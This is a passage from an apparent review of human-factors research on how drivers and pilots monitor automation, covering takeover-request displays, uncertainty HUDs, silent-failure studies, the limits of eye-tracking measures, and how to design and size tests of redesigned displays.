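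Clutter can't explain why pilots with a highway display on the panel missed blimps outside, because the highway didn't cover the blimps. Clutter could still matter on a HUD or headset, where symbols do cover the scene. In the search experiment, though, moving the cues from the centre of the view to 12.6° below it made no overall difference to speed or accuracy, perhaps because the cues were too small to get in the way.

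Trust is a better explanation for why people followed the wrong arrows. Wickens and Yeh cite an experiment in which more realistic terrain made people rely more on imperfect cues to danger. In another, pilots with a sharper weather image flew further into bad weather, although the data could be up to 12 minutes old. People seem to have assumed that a better picture meant more reliable information. But Warden and colleagues didn't measure how reliable people thought the cues were, and people might follow an arrow they don't fully trust if checking it takes another 30 seconds.

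Wickens and Yeh report that briefly dimming the main flight display helped pilots who were absorbed in it notice a warning elsewhere. The display's lower salience may explain this, but the dimming was also a sudden change exactly where the pilots were looking, so it may have worked as an alert. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing a display that dims suddenly with one that is equally dim throughout.

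For automated indicators, the evidence suggests that a rich display people can work from without looking elsewhere is a greater concern than a brief flash or a coloured border. A flash can draw the eyes briefly, but it gives people little reason to keep looking at it. The exception is a cue that hides other information while active, like the radar alert that darkened the rest of the screen.

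## Status displays in partly automated cars

Many new cars can steer and control their speed while the driver watches the road. SAE International, which sets engineering standards, calls this *Level 2* automation. The driver has to supervise the car at all times and step in when it makes a mistake, even if it gives no warning. At *Level 3*, the driver may watch a film or play a game but has to take control when the car issues an alert, which researchers call a *takeover request*. Level 3 drivers mainly have to respond to these alerts rather than notice failures themselves, so an experiment at one level may reveal little about the other.

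Unlike the mode changes that pilots miss, which appear on the panel, the hazards a driver must notice seldom appear on the car's status display. If the car hasn't detected a pedestrian, the display looks the same as it would on an empty road, and the driver can see the danger only by looking through the windscreen. Drivers who spend a larger share of their viewing time on the status display may therefore be monitoring less well.

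Drivers also have little time to respond. At 90 km/h, a car travels 50 metres while its driver reads a message for two seconds. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard, 2025) cites an earlier analysis in which drivers took about twice as long to detect completely unexpected events as ones they anticipated.

Airline pilots train on the automation of each type of aircraft they fly, whereas anyone with an ordinary licence can usually start using Level 2 automation without a lesson. *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020) criticises the SAE definition for leaving drivers to judge when to switch the automation on or off. It argues that drivers are unlikely to know when to do so, because the ways car and driver depend on each other are often hidden.

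### Predicting where drivers look

Horrey, Wickens and Consalus (2006) used terms from the SEEV model to predict where people look while driving. People drove a simulator by hand while doing a second task on an in-car display. The researchers varied how often each task needed attention and which task had priority. The model explained more than 90% of the variation in where people looked.

Priority had a clear effect on gaze, but the effect of expectancy depended on the task. People looked at the in-car display more when its task needed attention more often. They didn't look at the road more when staying in the lane became harder, probably because they could do much of that with peripheral vision. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021) cites evidence that experienced drivers can steer using peripheral vision alone. But drivers who had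 to rely on it responded slowly when the car ahead braked.

The close fit is less impressive than it sounds, because the model covered only two areas, the display and the outside world. If people divide nearly all their time between two areas, predicting the share for one also predicts the share for the other. The model also couldn't predict whether drivers would look at the right part of the road. It left out effort, so it doesn't predict the effect of moving the display. Horrey (2005), in *The Distracted Driver*, included the distance between the display and the road.

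The model suggests that status displays could be a problem in partly automated cars. Once the car is steering, drivers may give watching the road a lower priority. A display that changes often gives them something new to see, so it could easily draw their eyes from the road.

### One alert in three places

*Effects of various in-vehicle human–machine interfaces on drivers' takeover performance* (Shi, Chai and colleagues, 2024) compared the instrument panel, a head-up display on the windscreen and light strips around the edge of the view. Thirty students played Tetris on a phone while a simulated Level 3 car drove at 90 km/h. When a broken-down vehicle blocked the lane, the car beeped and showed a takeover request seven seconds before it would have reached the obstacle. Each student responded to four requests with each of the three displays.

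All the students received a request to take over, and for half of them it also showed which neighbouring lanes were safe. The panel and the HUD showed this with red and green lines beside a steering-wheel icon, and the light strips turned red or green on the relevant side. The next table combines the two groups and gives dwell shares for the seven seconds after the request.

| | Instrument panel | HUD | Light strips |
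|---|---|---|---|
| Time to take over | 2.69 s | 2.67 s | 2.45 s |
| Looking at the road | 64.1% | 64.3% | 68.4% |
| Looking at the broken-down vehicle | 21.7% | 16.7% | 20.1% |
| Looking at the request | 4.8% | 7.6% | 0.4% |

The light strips saved about a quarter of a second, or six metres at that speed, but takeovers were clearly faster only when the strips showed which lanes were safe. With the simpler request, the three displays produced similar takeover times, perhaps because the beeps gave students all the information they needed. The display's position made no significant difference to how sharply students braked or swerved.

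With the HUD, students looked at the road no more than they did with the instrument panel, and they took over no faster. This may be because they were looking at the phone when the request appeared, so they had to look up with either display. Someone who is already watching the road might benefit more from a HUD. Shi and colleagues cite a simulator study by Xu and colleagues in which a HUD led drivers to look at the event sooner after a takeover request.

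Shi and colleagues suggest that the HUD caused attentional tunneling, because students looked more at the request and less at the broken-down vehicle. But the absolute differences were small. Over seven seconds, students looked at the HUD request for about 0.5 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for the panel, and they took over just as quickly. Eye trackers also cannot reliably distinguish a look at a HUD symbol from a look at the road behind it. The result is a reason to keep windscreen messages short, but it is weak evidence of attentional tunneling.

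The content of the takeover request mattered at least as much as its location. Students who were told which lanes were safe manoeuvred more gently and tended to take over about 0.3 seconds sooner (*p* = 0.07). They also spent 6.5% of the time looking at their mirrors, compared with 12.4% for the others. Checking their mirrors less saves drivers time if the car is right about the lanes, but it may make them less likely to notice if the car has missed a motorcycle.

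The experiment tested alerts rather than monitoring. All three displays showed a steady blue signal while the automation was on, but the researchers analysed gaze only after the takeover request. Each student received 12 takeover requests in about 70 minutes, all with a sound. The results therefore can't show which display would best help a driver notice a failure that triggers no alert.

### Lights that drivers don't have to look at

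The dwell share of 0.4% suggests that students could use the light strips almost entirely with peripheral vision. Kotseruba and Tsotsos explain that this can work for a simple light but not for text because people can detect several objects in peripheral vision but struggle to tell them apart when they are close together. A strip on the left and another on the right avoid that problem because drivers don't have to read anything.

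The choice of colours is riskier. Position shows which lane the signal concerns, but only the colour shows whether that lane is safe, and people see green poorly far from where they are looking. Colour-blind drivers may also confuse red with green. A designer could make the unsafe side flash as well, so that drivers don't have to rely on colour alone. Movement may not make them respond any faster, though. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Borojeni and colleagues that found no noticeable difference in takeover performance between still and moving lights.

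Other researchers have used light strips continuously to show what the automation is doing and what it is about to do. According to Shi and colleagues, Yang and colleagues (2018) and Hecht and colleagues (2022) found that such strips improved drivers' experience and where they looked during automated driving. This use is closer to monitoring automation than responding to a takeover request is. But a blue strip that shows only that the automation is on stays blue when the car fails to detect a hazard, which is the same weakness the green "OK" light had in the complacency experiments.

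### Showing that the car is unsure

A car could warn drivers earlier by showing how confident it is. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 215 people in a Level 3 simulator. During a 14-minute drive, everyone watched short documentaries on a head-up display and pressed a button whenever they saw a particular roadside sign.

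One group had only the video. A second group also had bars beside the video that grew, moved and changed from green to red as uncertainty rose. For a third group, a message to check the environment replaced the picture when uncertainty was high, while the sound continued. A fourth group had both the bars and the interruptions. The next table uses data from the 209 people whose eye tracking worked.

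| Group | Average time looking at the video display |
|---|---|
| Video only | 473 s |
| Bars | 512 s |
| Interruptions | 376 s |
| Bars and interruptions | 355 s |

There was no sign that the bars drew drivers' eyes away from the video. The difference between the first two groups was not significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 48 seconds less looking at the video with the bars to 126 seconds more. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2026), a summary of the study by Seeing Machines, which made the eye tracker and employed two of the researchers, goes further, stating that the bars seemed to distract drivers, who ignored the suggestion to check their surroundings. The evidence that the bars failed to prompt more checking is fairly convincing, but the evidence that they added distraction is weaker.

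Interrupting the video worked better. People in the interrupted groups looked at the video less, partly because the picture disappeared for part of the drive, but they also looked at it less while it was playing normally. Near the end of the drive, when a pedestrian seemed about to step into the road, these groups monitored the hazard better, while the others mostly kept watching the video.

Gerber and colleagues conclude that adding the bars to the interruptions improved monitoring further, because people could see an interruption coming and look up beforehand. Their heatmaps suggest this, but the two groups' total viewing times differed by only 22 seconds, which was not significant.

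In SEEV terms, the bars should have been salient because they moved and changed colour. But drivers had little reason to act on them, since the car kept driving whether or not they looked up. The interruption removed the competing source of information instead of adding another. A designer can do that only if the driver is using a screen that the car controls, not a phone.

The uncertainty was the average rating of eighteen experts, not a real car's confidence. The experts had watched a recording of the drive and rated how difficult or unstable each moment seemed, from the viewpoint of either the automation or a human driver. Because their average rating controlled the bars and interruptions, these responded to difficulties that people could see, whereas a real system may be confident when it is wrong. The published results cover gaze, memory for the videos and usability ratings, but not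 takeovers. Seeing Machines acknowledges that more research is needed on whether the better monitoring would lead to safer takeovers.

Other ways of showing uncertainty have worked better. Gerber and colleagues describe a 2019 simulator experiment by Kunze and colleagues in which a display showed uncertainty as a heartbeat that quickened as fog thickened. Drivers directed their attention more appropriately, but the display interfered with their other activity. The interference might be part of why the display worked, though drivers might switch off a display that keeps interrupting them.

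In *Improving Driver Engagement During L2 Automation*, Pradhan, Crossman and Sypniewski used a head-up display to describe each upcoming situation to Level 2 drivers and how the car would behave. Drivers who weren't watching the road enough got a chime, a spoken description and a seat vibration, then a flashing red light bar if they still didn't look. Seven people drove with this system and with a simpler one that reacted only to how long they looked away.

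| | HUD and other messages | Gaze alerts only |
|---|---|---|
| Looking away from the road during automation | 60% | 52% |
| Looking at the road just before taking over | 77% | 58% |

Drivers looked away from the road more overall but watched it more when they were about to need to. That could be a sensible way to divide attention if the car warns them about every situation that matters. Pradhan and colleagues point out that the overall difference may also come from the alert rules. The simpler system warned drivers after seven seconds of inattention, while the other required only three consecutive seconds of looking at the road in every 30.

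Drivers also rated themselves as more aware and trusted the car more with the fuller system. But the study was a pilot, and its tests overstate how certain these differences are. For example, the test of satisfaction treated 70 answers from seven people as though they were independent. The fuller system also combined several kinds of message, so the HUD's contribution is unknown.

### When the car misses the hazard

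An augmented-reality windscreen can draw a box around each object the car has detected or show the car's planned path. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard cite two studies in which boxes around hazards, such as pedestrians or a braking car, made drivers less likely to overlook them. *Effects of Augmented-Reality-Based Assisting Interfaces on Drivers' Object-wise Situational Awareness* (2022) found that the benefit of highlighting depended heavily on traffic density and on the properties of the objects, and suggested highlighting only some objects.

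*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when such a display is wrong. Forty-eight drivers used a moving-base simulator of a Level 2 car. Twelve had no augmented-reality display, 12 saw boxes around detected objects, 12 saw the planned path as a green line, and 12 saw both. Half of each group drove in daylight and half at night.

Each driver faced six *silent failures*, in which the car didn't respond to a hazard and gave no alert. The hazard was a pedestrian or vehicle, either in view from the start or hidden at first, for example behind a parked car. Depending on the driver's group, the display left out the box around the hazard, drew a path straight into the hazard, or did both.

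Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 events analysed, with an average of about 1.1 seconds to spare. Visibility mattered far more than the type of display, which had no significant direct effect on whether they took over. In the study's model, the odds of a successful takeover were about 15 times lower at night than by day, and about nine times higher when the hazard was in view from the start.

These results fit the limits of the displays, which could help drivers realise that the car wasn't going to react but did little to help them find the hazard. A missing box doesn't attract attention, so the driver has to see the pedestrian first and then notice that the car hasn't marked them. A displayed path that leads into a pedestrian is more informative, but it also looks normal until the driver sees the pedestrian.

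Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the displays helped indirectly. In their analysis, all three displays raised drivers' ratings of their own awareness, and drivers with higher ratings took over more often. But drivers gave those ratings after each event, so someone who had just avoided a pedestrian may have felt more aware because of it. For the planned-path display, the indirect benefit was 0.33 on the model's scale and the remaining direct effect was −0.34. The two cancel out, although both estimates are imprecise.

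The ratings of trust are more troubling, because drivers gave them after events in which the car had failed and was about to hit something. Drivers who saw the planned path rated their trust about 16 points higher than those with no display, and drivers who saw both the path and the boxes about 21 points higher. Individual ratings ranged from 0 to 91. Perhaps drivers trusted the car more because they could see what it was going to do. The experiment didn't record eye movements, so it can't show whether the extra trust led them to watch the road less.

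Unlike Wu and Feit's drone experiment, this one had a control group without a display. If drivers had learned to look only at marked objects, those with boxes should have missed more hazards than the control group. Wang and colleagues found no sign of this, but with groups of 12 they could easily have missed a moderate effect. The drivers had practised with a silent failure beforehand and then met six more, so they had good reason not to rely on the boxes. A driver whose car has marked every pedestrian correctly for a year might respond very differently.

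*Saliency-Based Attention Shifting* (2025) proposes using HUD markers to lead the driver's eyes to hazards the car hasn't labelled. The markers would start where the driver is looking and move towards the hazard, much like the shrinking circles on the radar screen. They might help with an object the car can detect but not identify, but like any cue, they can't help with one the car hasn't detected.

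The takeover results for all these displays come from simulators, where a late response can't injure anyone. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard had 24 people drive a real car on a closed road while reading text on a HUD and watching for brake lights and roadside objects. But they drove by hand and knew what to look for, so the experiment didn't test whether they could supervise automation.

Studies of manual driving may also overstate the value of a central windscreen display in an automated car. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard cite studies in which graphics near the centre of the view helped drivers stay in lane, and another in which drivers with a display in the middle of the windscreen were more likely to hit a braking car. A Level 2 car already keeps itself in lane, so a central display would give its driver little extra help with lane-keeping but could still make a collision more likely.

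## How to test a redesigned display

The easiest thing to show about a redesigned display is that people look at it more. An hour of eye tracking yields thousands of fixations, whereas a reliable automated system may not fail once in that time. But looking more often doesn't mean that people would notice a failure. In *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust*, people looked at a robot's display about 16 times in six trials when it showed eyes that predicted the arm's next movement, and about three times when it stayed black. People had little reason to look at a blank screen, so they may have looked more only because the eyes gave them something to see.

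### What the gaze measures capture

Mumaw and Billman's *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* describes the main gaze measures that aviation researchers use. The next table compares four common ones.

| Measure | What it captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Dwell share | How a person divides viewing time among sources | When the looks happen and how long the gaps between them are |
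| Glance rate | How often a person checks a source | How long each look lasts and whether the looks are evenly spaced |
| Time to first fixation | How soon after a change a person looks at it | Whether the person notices the change |
| Transition count | How often a person's eyes move from one source to another | Whether the person compares the two sources or is just searching |

Dwell share is the glance rate multiplied by the average length of a look, so very different habits can produce the same figure. Looking for half a second every ten seconds gives a dwell share of 5%, and so does looking for three seconds once a minute. If the automation fails for ten seconds at a random moment, someone with the first habit is certain to look during the failure, while someone with the second has only a 13/60 chance, or about 22%.

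More importantly, dwell share doesn't show whether pilots looked at the mode label when the mode changed. *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024) reports when pilots looked at the label in Björklund and colleagues' simulator flights, which included 418 mode changes. They looked within ten seconds of 47% of the changes and between ten and 20 seconds after another 13%. They never checked the rest. A ten-second highlight around the new label would have disappeared before any look in more than half of these cases.

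An average can also hide a dangerous lapse. Sarter describes a pilot who, while abandoning a landing, watched the vertical flight path for 22 seconds and drifted sideways off course. Over an hour's flight, those 22 seconds would add only 0.6 percentage points to a dwell share.

Time to first fixation avoids these problems, but it needs a baseline. Someone who checks an indicator every ten seconds will look at it an average of five seconds after a random moment, even if nothing has changed. Researchers should therefore compare the delay after a change with the delay after randomly chosen moments. They also have to count the people who never looked. If they average only the delays of those who did, a display that most people ignore can appear to attract attention quickly.

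Transition counts are the hardest to interpret. Sarter describes an experiment by Brams and colleagues in which 30 airline pilots and 28 novices searched an instrument panel for malfunctions. The pilots moved their eyes between instruments more often than the novices, but people who performed poorly took more looks overall and shifted their gaze more often between instruments that were far apart. If transitions increase after a redesign, people may be cross-checking more or having more trouble finding what they need.

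### Looking without noticing

People may look at a display at the right moment and still not notice that something is wrong. *Best Practices for Evaluating Flight Deck Interfaces for Transport Category Aircraft* (Billman, Mumaw and Feary, 2019) describes a simulator experiment in which the autopilot display showed three modes that were wrong for the situation. Sixteen airline pilots had 48 opportunities in total to notice. They looked at the incorrect label in 42 cases and reported it in one. Sarter's account of what appears to be the same experiment gives somewhat lower counts of pilots who looked, but again almost none of them noticed.

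Some of the pilots may not have known that the modes were wrong. But seven pilots looked at one of the wrong labels and showed in a separate test that they knew which mode should have appeared. Six of them gave no sign of noticing the error. The one who noticed had looked at the label ten times over several minutes.

Looking and noticing can be much more closely linked. Billman and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people watched for aircraft that turned hostile. They detected 78% of the changes when they looked at the aircraft soon afterwards and 7% when they didn't.

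In these two experiments, a redesign that produced the same improvement on an eye tracker would produce very different gains in detection. Suppose a new layout raises the share of changes that people look at from 50% to 70%, and the extra looks are as effective as the old ones. Detection would rise from 43% to 57% with the figures for hostile aircraft, but only from 1.2% to 1.7% with the figures for autopilot modes, where one look in 42 led to a report.

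The 7% detection rate without a look suggests the opposite error, which is to assume that people miss whatever they don't look at. Mumaw and Billman note that pilots can pick up a moving airspeed scale, or the other pilot's larger movements, from peripheral vision. Drivers in the takeover experiment used light strips while spending only 0.4% of their viewing time on them. A test that relied on gaze would miss almost all of a good peripheral cue's benefit. However, some apparent cases of noticing without looking may be guesses or eye-tracker errors.

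Gaze data can still help explain why a display failed when they are combined with a record of what people did. In *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues found that pilots who completed a set of challenges seemed to look more at the most relevant displays and to shift their gaze more as the challenge changed.

| Looked in time? | Responded? | Likely explanation | What to try next |
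|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Nothing drew the person's eyes to the indicator | Move the indicator or add an onset cue |
| Yes | No | The person didn't take in the change or didn't know what it meant | Test the person's knowledge, then change the format or the training |
| No | Yes | Peripheral vision, a sound or the system's behaviour revealed the failure | Find out which, since the indicator may not deserve the credit |
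| Yes | Yes | The person probably noticed by looking | Check that the response came soon enough |

Mumaw and Billman suggest that the right control action may be the best evidence of awareness, because a person normally has to see and understand a problem before correcting it. What people say at the time is also good evidence. What they recall later is less reliable, because people forget what they noticed or work out what they must have seen.

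Asking people to report every change tells them what to look for. When testing a surprise failure, researchers can instead rely on people's actions and spontaneous remarks, then ask about the failure as soon as it is over. They can leave questions about what each mode means until the end of the session.

### One surprise per person

An unexpected event can surprise each participant only once. Newman and Foyle (2003), in *Test Scenarios for Rare Events*, point out that pilots in the original HUD experiment reacted faster to the second aircraft on the runway than to the first. They consider it highly questionable to use more than one such encounter per pilot.

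Researchers can also lead participants to expect a surprise. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes a study whose participants had access to a survey question about a well-known experiment with an unexpected gorilla, and anyone who read it might have started looking for one. Warnings and earlier trials with changes have a similar effect, because people then reserve some attention for what might happen next.

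One solution is to tell participants that the test has a different purpose. Newman and Foyle describe a flight experiment in which pilots thought the researchers were measuring how well they could navigate. Without warning, a safety pilot closed a valve that shut off the vacuum supply to two gyroscopic instruments. The pilots said afterwards that the failure had surprised them.

Another approach is to give each pilot many events, which yields more data but makes each event less surprising. Hofer and colleagues gave 12 pilots 16 events each, one in every takeoff-and-approach sequence. The pilots missed 36% of the events with a HUD and 26% with a head-down display. They must soon have realised that something would go wrong each time, so they probably missed fewer events than they would in ordinary flying. A test like this can show that a display is poor, but good results wouldn't show that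 it is adequate for a first failure.

A second surprise may still have some effect. In *Wouldn't It Be Nice to Not Fall for It Twice?*, Fuchs-Leitner, Horstmann and Ansorge (2026) found that violated expectations still affected attention after prior experience. But they measured reaction times and eye movements in a letter search, not whether people missed failures. In the pooled simulator studies, Hooey and colleagues found pilots missed 48% of first events and 29% of later ones, so testing the same people repeatedly could make a display seem much safer than it is.

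### How many people a test needs

If each person contributes one hit or miss, a test needs a lot of people. Suppose the true miss rate is *p*₁ with one layout and *p*₂ with the other, and *p̄* is the average of the two. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets a two-sided significance level of 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The miss rate for first events outside the cockpit was 0.55 with a highway display and 0.33 without one. Detecting a difference of that size takes 79 people per group, or 158 hours in the simulator for one comparison if each session takes an hour.

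With 12 people per group, the chance of detecting the same difference is less than one in five. Detecting a difference half as large, 0.55 versus 0.44, takes about 320 people per group, roughly four times as many as the full difference requires.

A perfect score in a small group is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance that all *n* people detect the event is (1 − *m*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

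*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If all 12 people in a test notice the display, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 22%. All 12 could therefore notice a display that more than a fifth of people would miss.

| People tested, all of whom detect the event | Miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Billman and colleagues suggest that a safety requirement should usually set a limit that nearly everyone must meet, rather than an average. For example, it might require 95% of pilots to respond within 120 seconds. According to the table, a test would need 59 pilots, all responding in time, to show with 95% confidence that a display meets that requirement.

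### A test, step by step

The following design tests whether a redesign helps people notice failures and whether it makes them miss anything else.

1. Choose a baseline layout, normally the one that people would otherwise use, and assign people at random to the baseline or the redesign. Without a baseline group, the small study of central gauges could not show whether moving them had helped. Participants should be ordinary users. Billman and colleagues warn that test pilots may be skilled enough to compensate for a bad design.

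2. Show the same information in both layouts. If the new display also adds a trend line or a prediction, nobody can tell whether its position or its content made the difference. To test a new position and a stronger cue separately, add a group for each.

3. Teach people how to respond without revealing that a failure is coming. Foyle and Hooey (2003), in *Improving Evaluation and System Design Through the Use of Off-Nominal Testing*, let pilots practise with unfamiliar taxiway stop lights because the pilots might not otherwise have known to brake. They advise against practising with an aircraft that cuts across the route, because the response is obvious and pilots would start to expect it. People supervising automation could practise taking control through planned handovers.

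4. Run the automation without a failure for a long time. In the early gauge experiments, the effect of constant reliability became substantial after about 20 minutes, so half an hour is a sensible minimum. Researchers can use this period to measure normal scanning and performance on the manual tasks.

5. Record gaze on every source, including the manual tasks and the outside view, to see which of them lose looks to the indicator. These measurements also show whether each person was working normally just before an event.

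6. Present three events, well separated by normal operation. One is an automation failure that the new cue marks. Another is a failure that the cue doesn't mark but that is just as visible in the data. The last is an unrelated event outside, such as a vehicle on the runway. People with the baseline layout get the same events without the new cue.

7. Vary the order of the events across people, using all six possible orders equally often in each group. Also swap which fault the cue marks, in case one of the two is easier to see.

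8. Set a time limit for each response in advance and record whether people met it. Afterwards, ask what they noticed and test whether they knew what the indicator meant.

The marked failure shows whether the cue works. The unmarked failure shows whether people have come to wait for the cue, which the drone experiment did not settle. The outside event shows whether the new display keeps people from noticing unrelated events.

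Foyle and Hooey recommend a different order, with milder events first and the most disruptive one in the final trial. They also keep normal and abnormal trials separate and make 80–90% of the trials normal. Their order keeps the most disruptive event from affecting other trials. In one of their experiments, the captain's HUD showed a wrong route that the first officer couldn't see, and one first officer sharply told the captain to communicate more, which could have affected how the two worked together for the rest of the day. But a fixed order would make it impossible to separate the effect of an event from the effect of its position. In the design above, the main measurements of normal work come before all three events, so less of the data needs this protection.

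Varying the order means that only a third of the people meet any particular event first. With 84 people per group, 28 in each group would meet the marked failure as a complete surprise. That is enough to tell a miss rate of 33% from one of 70%, but not from one of 55%. Getting 79 first encounters with every event would take 237 people per group. A team that can't test that many could start more people with the event it cares about most, and treat the later events as tests of people who are already alert.

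A redesign may reduce some misses and increase others. For example, the cue might cut misses from 55% to 33% for the failures it marks but raise them from 55% to 65% for the others. If all failures are equally harmful, the redesign reduces total misses only if the cue marks more than about 31% of failures. Researchers would then have to weigh that gain against any increase in missed outside events.

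Even a good simulator test may mispredict what happens in real operations. Newman and Foyle describe a simulator experiment in which the HUD symbols did not line up with the runway. Every pilot ignored the HUD and flew to the runway by eye. But when a gyro error caused a similar misalignment in a real aircraft, the pilot followed the HUD and ignored the outside world. Pilots did the same in a later flight study with a deliberate misalignment.

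### Screening designs with a model

Because these tests are expensive, it makes sense to reject poor layouts beforehand with a model such as N-SEEV. The model can also assess procedures that no pilot has used. For example, Wickens and colleagues predicted that a pilot flying alone would miss 58% of engine failure indications while monitoring a special display for closely spaced parallel approaches. That figure may be off by many percentage points, but it is high enough to justify testing the procedure with pilots.

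A model can also show that a test isn't worth running. In the earlier worked example, superimposing the gauges on the tracking task raised detection from 33% to 38%. With one failure per person, confirming that gain would take more than 1,400 people per group. A designer would do better to look for a change with a larger predicted effect.

N-SEEV can't predict whether people will understand what they see, because it counts an event as noticed once the simulated eye reaches it. Based on the pilots' looks at the three wrong autopilot modes, it could have counted as many as 42 detections, when there was only one. It also doesn't predict whether people will learn to wait for a cue. Billman and colleagues note that no model they know of includes every factor that affects how well a device works. Wickens and colleagues could check N-SEEV only against simulator data, because there are very few measurements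 of how pilots respond to such failures in real flight.
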